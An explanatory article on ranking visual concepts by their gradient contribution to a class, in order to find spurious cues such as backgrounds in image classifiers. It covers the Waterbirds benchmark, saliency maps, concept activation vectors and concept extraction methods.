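# Ranking concepts by their gradient contribution to a class, and using the ranking to find spurious concepts in image classifiers

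## Concepts, gradients and spurious cues in image classifiers

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "zebra" or "waterbird", to a photograph. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. Training favours any visual cue that predicts the label in those examples, even one that has little to do with the object. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, the network may learn to use grass as a cue for "cow" and fail on a cow in a desert. Researchers call such a cue spurious. An ordinary test set often fails to expose it, because the test photographs tend to come from the same source and show the same correlation.

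Ranking concepts by their gradient contribution is one way to look for spurious cues in a trained network. An analyst first expresses the network's internal activity in terms of concepts, which are recognisable visual properties such as stripes, water or a bill. The analyst then uses gradients to measure how much each concept affects a class's score, combines the measurements over many images, and examines the concepts that rank high. The ranking describes a whole class, unlike a saliency map, which is a heat map of the influential pixels in a single image.

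### From an image to a score

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The analyst picks a layer and splits the network there into two functions. The first, g, maps an image x to its activation a = g(x), the vector of numbers at that layer. The second, h, maps the activation to one score per class, called a logit, and h_y(a) is the logit of class y. The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

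The gradient of a logit, ∇h_y(a), is a vector with one entry for each entry of the activation a. Each gradient entry gives the rate at which the logit changes as the corresponding activation entry increases and the others stay fixed. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient. The gradient describes only small changes around one activation, and if it varies sharply nearby, the logit may respond quite differently to a large change. A large gradient also does not by itself mean that the label is about to flip, because raising the logit for "waterbird" alters the prediction only if it overtakes the logit for "landbird".

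The first caution disappears at the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits. There the logit is a weighted sum plus a constant:

h_y(a) = w_y · a + b_y

The gradient is the weight vector w_y. It is the same for every image, and it predicts the effect of a change of any size in the activation.

### Directions that stand for concepts

The linear representation hypothesis is an assumption that links these numbers to visual properties. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) states the hypothesis as the claim that networks learn to represent meaningful concepts as directions in their activation space, and that each concept is present in each image with some measurable strength. The direction for concept k is its concept vector, v_k. Analysts learn these vectors from example images or extract them from the activations.

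Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) brought the idea to image classification in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To check whether a direction means what its name suggests, they sorted pictures by how closely their activations align with it. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because chief executives wear suits. The direction had captured a real association, though a looser one than the job title suggests.

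Given a concept vector, the analyst can ask how fast the logit changes when the activation moves a little way along it. Kim and colleagues defined this sensitivity as a directional derivative:

lim (ε → 0) [h_y(a + εv_k) − h_y(a)] / ε = ∇h_y(a) · v_k

Concept ranking takes the derivative of the class score with respect to a property that a person can name, such as stripes for the class "zebra", whereas a saliency map takes it with respect to a pixel.

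Sensitivity leaves open how much of the concept an image contains. For that, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, write the activation as an approximate sum of concept vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient:

a ≈ u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + … + u_Kv_K

The concept coefficient u_k is the strength of concept k in this image. By the chain rule, feeding the sum back into h and differentiating with respect to u_k gives the sensitivity again, ∇h_y(a) · v_k. Multiplying the sensitivity by the coefficient gives one common measure of the concept's contribution to the logit.

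A concept's contribution to a logit can differ from the logit's sensitivity to that concept, as an invented example shows. Suppose a photograph of a gull over the sea has a coefficient of 3 for water and 1 for a hooked bill, and that at the penultimate layer the waterbird logit has a sensitivity of 0.8 to water and 1.5 to the bill. Water then contributes 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 to the logit and the bill contributes 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, although the logit is more sensitive to the bill. If the same gull were in front of a forest, the water coefficient and water's contribution would both drop to zero, but the sensitivity to water would still be 0.8. At this layer, the contributions add up to the logit, apart from the constant and any part of the activation that the concepts don't reconstruct.

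### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They built the dataset so that they could control how often each kind of bird appears with each background. They took bird photographs from an existing collection and labelled seabirds and waterfowl (such as gulls, albatrosses, puffins and mallards) as waterbirds and the rest as landbirds. They then cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a new scene. Water scenes show the ocean or a natural lake, and land scenes show a bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of landbirds have land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

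Bird and background together define four groups. The training counts below are from *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026), and the test counts are from *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026).

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
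| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |

A classifier that uses only the background would score 95% on a test set with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training set. But it would misclassify every waterbird on land and every landbird on water, so its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group fares worst, would be zero.

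Real networks can come close to this. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, in the usual way. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, the average was only 3.5 points lower, at 93.8%, while worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. Training accuracy did not reveal the fully trained network's weakness either, since it classified every group in the training set perfectly.

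The average hides errors on the worst group partly because of how Sagawa and colleagues computed it. The test set is balanced by background and the training set is not, so they weighted each group's test accuracy by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land therefore count for 1.2% of the total, and getting 40% of them wrong lowers the average by about half a point. Roder and Schweighofer count every test image equally and report 93.6% overall and 74.9% for the worst group, again with a ResNet-50. Averages from different papers may measure different things, and even worst-group accuracy under "standard training" varies by 15 points with the training recipe.

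Even with equal counting, overall accuracy can hide a model's reliance on the background. In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025), one model scores 84.7% on 1,000 test images. Its accuracy is 97.6% and 98.2% in the two groups where bird and background match, but 70.5% and 77.0% in the two where they do not. When only the background is left in the picture, the model still classifies most images in the matching groups correctly (90.6% and 97.3%), but it gets most of the others wrong, with accuracy falling to 30.3% and 34.5%.

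Newer and larger models have narrowed the gap between overall and worst-group scores unevenly. Roder and Schweighofer also tested models that had no training on Waterbirds. CLIP, which matches images to text descriptions, scored 60.0% overall and 31.5% on its worst group. Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, scored 86.5% and 70.6% when instructed to ignore the background. Sahoo and colleagues swapped the backgrounds behind the same birds and found that this changed the model's margin, the difference between its two highest logits, so low group scores without Waterbirds training may not be due only to birds that are hard to recognise. The benchmark table in *$A^2$* (2026) lists 98.0% on average and 94.9% for the worst group with the largest DINOv2 network, against 90.9% and 78.7% with the smallest. Both networks' results come from centre-cropped images, which raises the scores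 because the birds in Waterbirds tend to be in the middle.

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires someone to suspect the background in advance and label it in every test image. The measure also shows which groups have the most errors, but not what inside the network causes them. Concept rankings are an attempt to find spurious cues in a trained network without anyone having to suspect a particular cue first.

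### Important, spurious and detrimental concepts

A concept that ranks high is important, meaning that the network uses it to score the class. A concept can be present in an image without being important. In an example from Fel and colleagues, a "grass" concept may help to describe the activation for a photograph of a St Bernard on a lawn, yet have little to do with the prediction. A concept's importance does not show whether the network ought to use it.

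An important concept is spurious if the network uses it because it accompanied the class in training, though it does not define the class. A core concept, such as a bird's bill, is part of what defines the class. Telling the two apart requires a view about what the class is, and researchers do this in different ways. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 relied on a causal definition. More common reasons for calling a cue spurious were that it would not generalise to new data (44% of papers) or was not relevant to the task (36%). The Waterbirds dataset relies on a judgement of relevance, that habitat is not part of what makes a bird a waterbird. This is easy to accept for a dataset of cut-out birds, but a field ornithologist might reasonably want a classifier to use habitat.

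A concept is detrimental if its use causes errors on a stated set of images. The set has to be stated because the same concept can be harmless on one set and damaging on another. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) studied classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that the classifiers had learned to associate bird feeders with the class "hummingbird". A feeder was visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images, and part of one in another 15%. This association need not cause errors on test images where feeders appear with hummingbirds in the same way. But the classifiers also predicted "hummingbird" for photographs of a feeder with no bird, or with bees on it. Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature "harmful" only if it can trigger the class on its own.

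It is tempting to treat "spurious" and "detrimental" as one property. They come apart in both directions.

A spurious concept can raise test accuracy. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show this with a small example. Suppose the target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are core features, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Training picks the smallest weights that fit. Without s, it puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and none on z₂, because the example contains no information about z₂. With s, it can fit the example with smaller weights, 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, and the prediction becomes 2z₁ + αz₂. This is exactly right if α is 2, so removing s makes the model worse, but if α is −2, removing s makes it better. The training example is the same for both values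 of α, so it can't be used to determine whether removing s will help.

Khani and Liang found the same effect in a network trained to detect lipstick in celebrity portraits, with earrings as the spurious feature. Removing the earrings feature lowered average accuracy, but the network that kept it lost much of its accuracy when they altered the feature at test time. Sagawa and colleagues' results on Waterbirds are roughly similar. In a broader search over training settings, their standard network scored 97.0% on average and 63.7% on the worst group, while one trained to do well on the worst group scored 93.5% and 91.4%. Relying on the background appears to add a few points to average accuracy as long as the backgrounds keep their training proportions, although the two networks differ in more than their use of the background.

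A core concept can cause errors. Fel and colleagues found that peel texture was the leading concept in 90% of the lemon images they examined with an ImageNet network. The texture is a legitimate sign of a lemon, but the network also labelled an orange as a lemon, and they used the concept scores to trace the mistake to the peel texture that the two fruits share. A legitimate concept may therefore be detrimental on a set of oranges. The evidence is thin because it consists of the scores for one photograph, and a test that altered the texture would be stronger. But the mechanism is ordinary, since different classes can share parts.

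So a ranking supplies only the first of the three judgements. A person who knows what the class means has to judge whether a concept is spurious, and judging whether it is detrimental requires images with known labels, usually an audit set held out from training and used to examine the finished model. Class labels can be enough. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) audited a Waterbirds network with 82.1% overall and 45.9% worst-group accuracy without giving its method background labels.

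### The procedure

Details vary between methods, but a full audit runs as follows.

1. Choose a layer and a set of concepts, and obtain a vector v_k for each concept.
2. For each audit image, compute the activation a, the coefficients u_k and the gradient of the class logit h_y(a), and score every concept.
3. Combine the scores over many images into one class-level score per concept, and rank the concepts.
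4. Repeat the ranking with different images and random seeds, and set aside concepts whose position does not hold.
5. Inspect the leading concepts to decide which are spurious, and use misclassified images to find which may be detrimental.
6. Remove each flagged concept from the activations and measure accuracy again, by group if group labels exist.

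## Why heat maps of single images do not describe a class

A single heat map can expose a spurious cue. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined an older kind of image classifier that scored well on horses in a standard benchmark. For some horse photographs, the heat map was brightest in the lower left corner, over a line of text giving the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse images carried such a tag. When the researchers pasted one onto a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse". The heat map led them to a real fault, but each map covers only one photograph, and it is hard to draw conclusions about the class "horse" from such maps.

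### Computing a saliency map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a simple case. If a logit were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any one image x it behaves approximately like one, with the derivatives of the logit, again from one backward pass, as the weights. A colour pixel has three values (red, green and blue) and therefore three derivatives, of which Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest in absolute value:

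M_ij(x) = max over c of |∂h_y(g(x)) / ∂x_ijc|

Here i and j are the pixel's row and column, and c is the colour channel. A pixel is bright on the map if a small change to it would move the logit a lot. Because of the absolute value, the map doesn't show whether the logit would go up or down.

The map shows which parts of this image the logit is sensitive to, and these are often the parts that contain the object. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 contest, with a network trained only on class labels. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, whose training included location labels.

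Raw gradient maps are noisy. Several methods try to clean them up, but they all still produce a separate map for each image. *SmoothGrad* (2017) averages the maps of many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, so that the pixel scores sum to the difference between the two images' logits. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) presents Grad-CAM as the next step after raw maps. Grad-CAM works at a late layer made up of feature maps, which are grids that record where in the image a learned pattern occurs. It averages the gradient over each grid to get a weight, adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse heat map.

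### Averaging pixels and averaging concepts

A heat map of one image is weak evidence about a class. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that a map can look sensible simply because the image doesn't contain the spurious cue. Comparing two maps doesn't help much. Kim and colleagues imagine maps of two cat pictures, with the ears brighter in one map than in the other. The maps provide no rule for deciding from this difference how important ears are to the class "cat".

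A pixel-by-pixel average of many images' heat maps does not describe a class either, because the same pixel may show sky in one photograph, a wing in the next and water in a third. For ships, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the bright region was the wheelhouse in some images and the sails or the bow in others. The average map was brightest in the centre of the frame, which probably reflects how people photograph ships more than how the network recognises them.

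Averaging heat maps does work when all the images share a layout. In *Global explainability in aligned image modalities*, Engelmann, Storkey and Bernabeu (2021) averaged Grad-CAM maps for photographs of the retina. They mirrored the right eyes so that each pixel showed roughly the same part of the eye in every photograph, then compared the average map for each disease with the places where doctors expect to see it. Brain scans can be lined up in the same way, and chest X-rays nearly line up already, but everyday photographs rarely share a layout.

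The chain rule shows where the difficulty comes from. A pixel gradient is the activation gradient carried back through the first part of the network, g:

∇ₓh_y(g(x)) = J_g(x)ᵀ ∇h_y(a)

The Jacobian matrix J_g(x) lists how strongly each activation entry changes with each pixel. At the penultimate layer, ∇h_y(a) is the same for every image, so raw gradient maps for a class differ only because of J_g(x), which depends on what the image contains and where.

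A concept's sensitivity, ∇h_y(a) · v_k, does not involve J_g(x). The vector v_k is also the same for every image, so a coefficient of 3 for water means the same thing whether the water is at the top or bottom of the frame. An average over a thousand images therefore combines comparable quantities.

This assumes that the concept vector isn't tied to a position in the image. Many layers have a separate activation for each pattern at each position, so a method that doesn't account for this can produce one concept for grass at the bottom of the image and another for grass at the top. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) criticises an earlier method for this, and avoids the problem by averaging the activations over all positions before extracting concepts.

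Another way to summarise maps is to cluster them instead of averaging their pixels. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this for the horse images and found four clusters: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding scenery, the source tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide ones. They didn't need to suspect the tag beforehand, which is an advantage. But the method split one cue into two clusters, apparently because the tag sits in a different place in each format. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, expect the same of any watermark whose position varies. When Delzer and Bender tried clustering on harder data, it also worked poorly for complex cues and very small groups.

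Hinns and Martens instead use a second model to outline and name regions such as "mane" or "hooves", and average the saliency of each named region across images. They tested this by placing watermarks in random corners of zebra photographs. The watermark stood out once about 15% of the zebra training images had one, although the effect on accuracy stayed small until 25% did. However, they had to think of watermarks beforehand, because "watermark" was one of the twelve regions they gave the second model. Their method works because it uses names instead of pixel positions, which makes it similar to a concept method.

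### Which property of the region mattered

Even a named region has many properties the network could have used. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows a heat map for a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, that is brightest on the head, around a black eye and a red stripe. The map does not show whether the colour of these parts mattered, their shape, or both. Maps for other birds were also nearly always brightest on the head or upper body, so the location does little to explain why the network chose one species over another.

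Heat maps of Waterbirds images have the same ambiguity. A map that is bright over the lake behind a gull could come from a network that uses the colour blue, the texture of ripples, or the flat horizon. These networks would fail on different photographs. Some properties, such as background texture and an overall colour cast, cover exactly the same pixels, and Delzer and Bender note that a pixel map can hardly separate them.

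Concepts can separate properties that share a location, if the network represents them as different directions. In one example from *Visual-TCAV* (2024), a network labelled an ox as a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. A heat map could have shown that the animal's coat mattered, but not which property of the coat. Fel and colleagues give another example, in which a ResNet-50 labelled an astronaut on the Moon as a "shovel". Their method, CRAFT, traced the label mainly to two concepts they named "dirt" and "ski pants". Dirt is common in pictures of shovels, and people shovelling snow often wear ski pants. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one picture and on names that the researchers chose.

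### The caption experiment

Kim and colleagues compared class-level concept scores with saliency maps in a setting where they knew roughly what the right answer was. They wrote a caption at the bottom of photographs from three classes (zebra, cab and cucumber) and varied how often the caption was wrong. With no noise, every picture of a cab had the word "cab" on it. At 30% noise, each picture had a 30% chance of carrying a random word, such as "rabbit", instead. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level. A network could learn to classify pictures using the object, the caption or both.

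The researchers tested each network on photographs without captions to estimate which cue it used. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have been able to rely on the object, and if accuracy fell, it had presumably depended on the caption. They also built two kinds of concept vector, one from ordinary images of the class and one from captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels. Each concept's score was the share of the class's images for which the class logit had a positive sensitivity to that concept.

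The scores closely followed the estimated ground truth. Judging by the accuracy tests, all four networks used the object more than the caption to classify cabs, even the network whose captions were always right. The object concept scored high for all four. For cucumbers, how much the networks used each cue depended on the caption noise. As captions became less reliable, both the accuracy on cucumber images without captions and the object concept's score rose.

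Kim and colleagues then asked 50 people recruited online to work out the same thing from saliency maps. They used two networks, the ones with 0% and 100% noise, and two types of map, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Each person saw maps for only one network and did six tasks, one for each combination of class and map type. In each task, the person looked at four images with their maps, rated the importance of the object and the caption on ten-point scales, and rated their own confidence on a five-point scale.

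People identified the more important cue 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. In more than half of the conditions, they either rated the two cues about equally or favoured the wrong one. For cabs, they thought the caption mattered more when captions were perfect, and saw no clear difference when captions were random and could not have helped the network. They were also about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one type of map conveyed the right answer, the other did not, so a user who picked the wrong type would have had no warning.

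The result for the concept scores is encouraging, but the test was small, with three classes, and rather favourable to the scores, because the researchers supplied the only two candidate cues. The ground truth was also approximate. A network that does well without captions may still use them when they are present, and poor performance without them may partly be due to the test images being unlike any in the training data.

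The human study also does not quite compare saliency maps with concept scores directly, because the researchers read the scores as numbers while the participants judged the maps by eye. Nobody asked a second group to interpret the concept scores. Because the captions were always at the bottom of the image, a short program could have added up the saliency in that strip and compared it with the rest. The study therefore measures how well people read the maps more than how much information the maps contain.

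Saliency maps do seem hard to read. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, gave 200 people highlighted charts of simulated data and asked them to predict a classifier's decisions. Even when the highlighting was correct by construction, only some participants did much better than chance. The type of map also matters. In a study by Achtibat and colleagues, people tried to tell whether a network had used a black border around the image. Those looking at integrated gradients were near chance, although they were the most confident group, while those looking at Grad-CAM recognised such use 75% of the time. So the 52% is good evidence against trusting one's impression of a few maps, but weaker evidence against saliency maps in general.

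### What class-level scores leave out

A class-level score does not show where a concept appears in an image. An analyst who sees "water" near the top of a ranking may want to check that the concept responds to the lake and not to the bird's plumage, so several methods compute a separate heat map for each concept. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) computes one for every concept in every image, sums its values over all positions, and averages the sums over the class. This average is meaningful, unlike a pixel-by-pixel average, because summing within each image removes position before the images are combined. So far, its concept maps work for convolutional networks but not for vision transformers, the other main type of image network.

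Class averages can also hide a large effect that occurs in only a small group of images. Suppose the source tag adds 2.0 to the "horse" logit in a fifth of the images and nothing in the others, while a rider adds 0.5 in every image. The averages are 0.4 for the tag and 0.5 for the rider, so the tag ranks lower even though its effect is four times as large wherever it appears. Hinns and Martens reduce this problem for their named regions by also reporting the average over just the images that contain the region, and the number of those images. Here, that average would be 2.0 for the tag.

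A good description of a class does not necessarily help people predict what the network will do with a particular picture. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether a network would label each of 40 images "zebra". Those with no explanation were right 69% of the time, and those with class-level concept scores were right 65% of the time. Participants who also had concept scores for the individual image were right 82% of the time. Many of the images were edge cases, such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey, for which a summary of typical zebras is least likely to be useful.

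Fel and colleagues got a better result for class-level concepts with a network that had learned a biased way of telling huskies from wolves. People who saw only the class-level concepts predicted its decisions on new images 38% more accurately than people who saw no explanations. The gain was 34% with Grad-CAM, the best of the saliency methods, and 53% with the class-level concepts plus a heat map for each. On a harder task, with two species of fox, none of the explanations helped.

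## Choosing the concepts and the layer

An auditor can obtain a concept vector by picking a concept, such as stripes, collecting pictures of it and learning its direction from them. Alternatively, the auditor can use an algorithm to break the activations down into recurring directions, then interpret each one. The choice matters because a spurious cue can only appear in the ranking if it is among the concepts.

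### Learning a concept from example images

To learn a vector for "striped" with the method of Kim and colleagues, the auditor collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network and records the activations at the chosen layer. The auditor then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier computes v · a + b for each activation a and labels it "striped" when the result is positive. The vector v, called the concept activation vector (CAV), is perpendicular to the classifier's flat decision boundary and points towards the striped side.

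The concept does not have to be one of the network's classes, and its example pictures can come from anywhere. A few pictures are sometimes enough. Using 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. This agrees with earlier work in which an image synthesised to excite a dumbbell neuron showed an arm holding the weight.

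The counterexamples also affect the vector. If they are random photographs, a vector for stripes may partly represent texture in general. Kim and colleagues therefore used dotted and meshed textures as counterexamples when they wanted to know what was specific to stripes.

This method tests only the cues that someone thought of, which is a drawback for an audit. Kim and colleagues suspected that networks had picked up associations with gender, tested for them, and found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". But nobody would have had a reason to collect pictures of source tags before someone noticed them on the horse photographs.

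### Extracting concepts from the activations

Extraction usually starts with many images of one class. Their activations form the rows of a matrix A, with one row per image. The algorithm looks for a matrix V, whose K columns are concept vectors, and a matrix U of concept coefficients, such that

A ≈ UVᵀ

Each row of this equation is the sum a ≈ u_1v_1 + … + u_Kv_K for one image. The algorithm chooses U and V to minimize the squared error ‖A − UVᵀ‖². Many pairs of U and V give the same minimum error, because one can blend the concept vectors and adjust the coefficients to compensate, which leaves the product UVᵀ unchanged. Fel and colleagues showed that the common extraction methods all minimize this error but add different conditions.

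**K-means** assigns each image to exactly one concept, so each row of U contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Each concept vector is the average of a cluster of similar activations. A photograph of a gull over the sea can belong to a "water" cluster or a "bill" cluster but not both, which is a serious limitation when the aim is to separate an object from its background.

**Principal component analysis (PCA)** requires the concept vectors to be perpendicular to each other and of length 1 (VᵀV = I). They follow the directions in which the activations vary most, and no other set of K vectors gives a smaller error. However, PCA can overlook something that all the images share. Fel and colleagues give the example of a dog's head in the class "dog". PCA could similarly understate water among the waterbirds of the Waterbirds dataset, since nearly all of them appear against a water background.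 PCA also produces negative coefficients, which are hard to interpret as amounts of a concept such as water.

**Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF)** requires all entries in U and V to be non-negative. Concepts can then add to each other but never cancel, which tends to produce recognisable parts. The activations must also be non-negative, as they are in layers that end by replacing negative values with zero. CRAFT uses this method.

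**Sparse autoencoders** compute the coefficients with a small neural network and allow only a few of them to be non-zero at a time. In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, applied to vision transformers, the coefficients and the reconstruction are

u = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec u + b_dec

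ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the columns of W_dec are the concept vectors. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. Stevens and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the activations of small image patches from all of ImageNet, instead of on whole images from one class. They learned 24,576 concepts for a CLIP network, which is 32 times the number of entries in the activation.

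Fel and colleagues compared PCA, K-means and NMF at the penultimate layer of three networks, using ten ImageNet classes. They measured stability by extracting concepts from different subsets of the images, matching the concepts across subsets, and calculating how much the matched vectors differed. The table gives the range over the three networks.

| Method | Relative reconstruction error (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher means fewer active concepts) | Instability (lower is better) |
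|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54–0.73 | 0.00 | 0.38–0.43 |
| K-means | 0.66–0.84 | 0.95 | 0.04–0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57–0.75 | 0.44–0.68 | 0.14–0.17 |

Fel and colleagues concluded that NMF is the best compromise, and it comes second in every column. K-means is more stable, so the main reason to prefer NMF is that it lets an image contain several concepts. All three methods leave a large reconstruction error, and a cue in the unreconstructed part of the activation cannot appear in the ranking, however much it affects the logit.

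The comparison had no figures for sparse autoencoders. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports some for the DINOv2 network, with 2,000 concepts. Two widely used kinds of sparse autoencoder accounted for about 90% of the variation in the activations, against 67% and 55% for two variants of NMF. But retraining the sparse autoencoders with a different random seed replaced, roughly speaking, half their concepts. Concepts matched between runs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.54 (1 would mean identical directions), against 0.93 for the NMF variants.

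Their remedy is to build each concept vector as a weighted average of 32,000 cluster centres of real activations, plus a small correction. This keeps the concepts close to the data. It raised the similarity between runs to 0.93 and still accounted for 89% of the variation.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues also tested whether the methods find the right concepts, by measuring how accurately a single concept could detect each object in collages of four known objects. Accuracy was about 77% with K-means, 83–84% with an NMF variant, 81–83% with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 94–96% with the stabilised one. So despite their closer reconstruction, ordinary sparse autoencoders were no more accurate than the NMF variant. On real photographs, however, *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that they recovered labelled parts of scenes better than K-means,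 PCA and an NMF variant on almost every measure.

### Searching for a cue that nobody suspects

Extraction is more useful when the spurious cue is unknown, because it produces candidate concepts without a hypothesis. *BlueGlass* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to extract concepts from an object detector, a network that locates objects in a picture. One concept responded strongly to hands, and the detector tended to report handheld objects, such as knives and mobile phones, even where they were missing or hard to see.

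*Position* (2025) argues for this division of labour more generally. Two large evaluations had found that sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines at detecting concepts specified in advance, and the paper argues that their real use is to find concepts the researcher could not have specified. The evidence on known concepts comes from language models, but it seems reasonable to expect the same of images, since an auditor who already suspects watermarks can test for them more directly with a set of watermarked pictures than by searching through thousands of extracted concepts.

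Extraction can still miss the cue, because it chooses concepts that reduce the reconstruction error, whether or not they affect the class. A concept for a source tag that appears in only a few images would reduce the error very little, so with a small K the extracted concepts may all represent coats, grass and sky. Extraction may also fail to separate things that nearly always occur together. Very few waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set are on land, so there is little evidence for separating the bird from the water. Adding images of landbirds on water would help.

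An extracted concept may also cover only part of what its name suggests. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), sparse autoencoders trained without a certain concept could still detect a substantial part of it by combining other features. These detections could be precise, but they did not cover the whole concept. If a "water" concept responds to the open sea but not to ponds, the network would seem to rely on water less than it does.

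The two approaches work well in sequence. The auditor can first extract concepts and pick out the suspicious ones, then collect example images to test each one separately.

### How a concept vector goes wrong

A CAV can separate the examples perfectly and still point in the wrong direction. The linear classifier is trained to separate two sets of pictures, and it will use any information that helps, including information about things other than the concept. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) calls these things distractors.

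In an invented example, each activation has only two numbers, and adding stripes to an image shifts its activation by (1, 0). Brightness varies independently of stripes and moves the activation along (1, 1). The linear classifier separates images with and without stripes best along a direction that brightness doesn't affect, so its CAV is close to (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from the true direction of stripes. If a class's logit has the gradient (0, 1), its sensitivity to stripes is zero but its sensitivity to the CAV is negative, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that stripes count against the class.

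Pahde and colleagues replace the classifier with a simple difference of means:

v_k = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

They arrive at this by reversing the prediction problem, looking for the direction that best predicts the activation from the label rather than the label from the activation. In the example, brightness averages out because it varies in the same way in both sets, and the difference is (1, 0), as it should be. They call the result a pattern-based CAV.

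The experiments tested this on three datasets in which the same image could be produced with and without the concept: photographs of skin lesions with added timestamps, brightened X-rays of hands, and generated cartoon birds whose class depended on a single body part. The change in activation between the two versions of an image gave the true direction. Pattern-based CAVs were closer to it than classifier-based ones on all three datasets, in all 13 convolutional layers of one network. Classifier-based CAVs were better at separating images with the concept from images without it, so they remain the better choice for detection.

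The difference also affected the concept scores. Since each cartoon bird's class depended on one part, the class logit should have been consistently sensitive to that part. Pattern-based CAVs showed this sensitivity in all three networks tested, but classifier-based CAVs gave weaker scores in two of them, and in one case a wing appeared to count against the class it defined.

### False positive CAVs

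Averaging removes a distractor only if it is equally common in both sets of pictures. If most of the cars in the examples are on roads and most of the counterexamples have no road, the difference of means also represents roads. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) examined the extent of this problem for 148 kinds of object in a ResNet-50.

They trained an ordinary CAV for each object, such as a horse, using 50 pictures that contained the object and 50 that did not. They ran the horse CAV on other pictures without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly identified as containing one. They then trained a second CAV to recognise these false positives, so its "horse" examples contained no horses. On held-out pictures, the ordinary CAVs detected their objects with an average accuracy of 81%, compared with 74% for the false positive CAVs.

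High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a CAV represents the intended concept. The two kinds of CAV also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms. Some of the overlap may be harmless, since a cow mistaken for a horse has legs and a hide, which are fair evidence for a horse. But images synthesised to match the ordinary "car" CAV showed vegetation and road, and the "building" CAV often relied on the upper corners of the picture, probably to detect sky.

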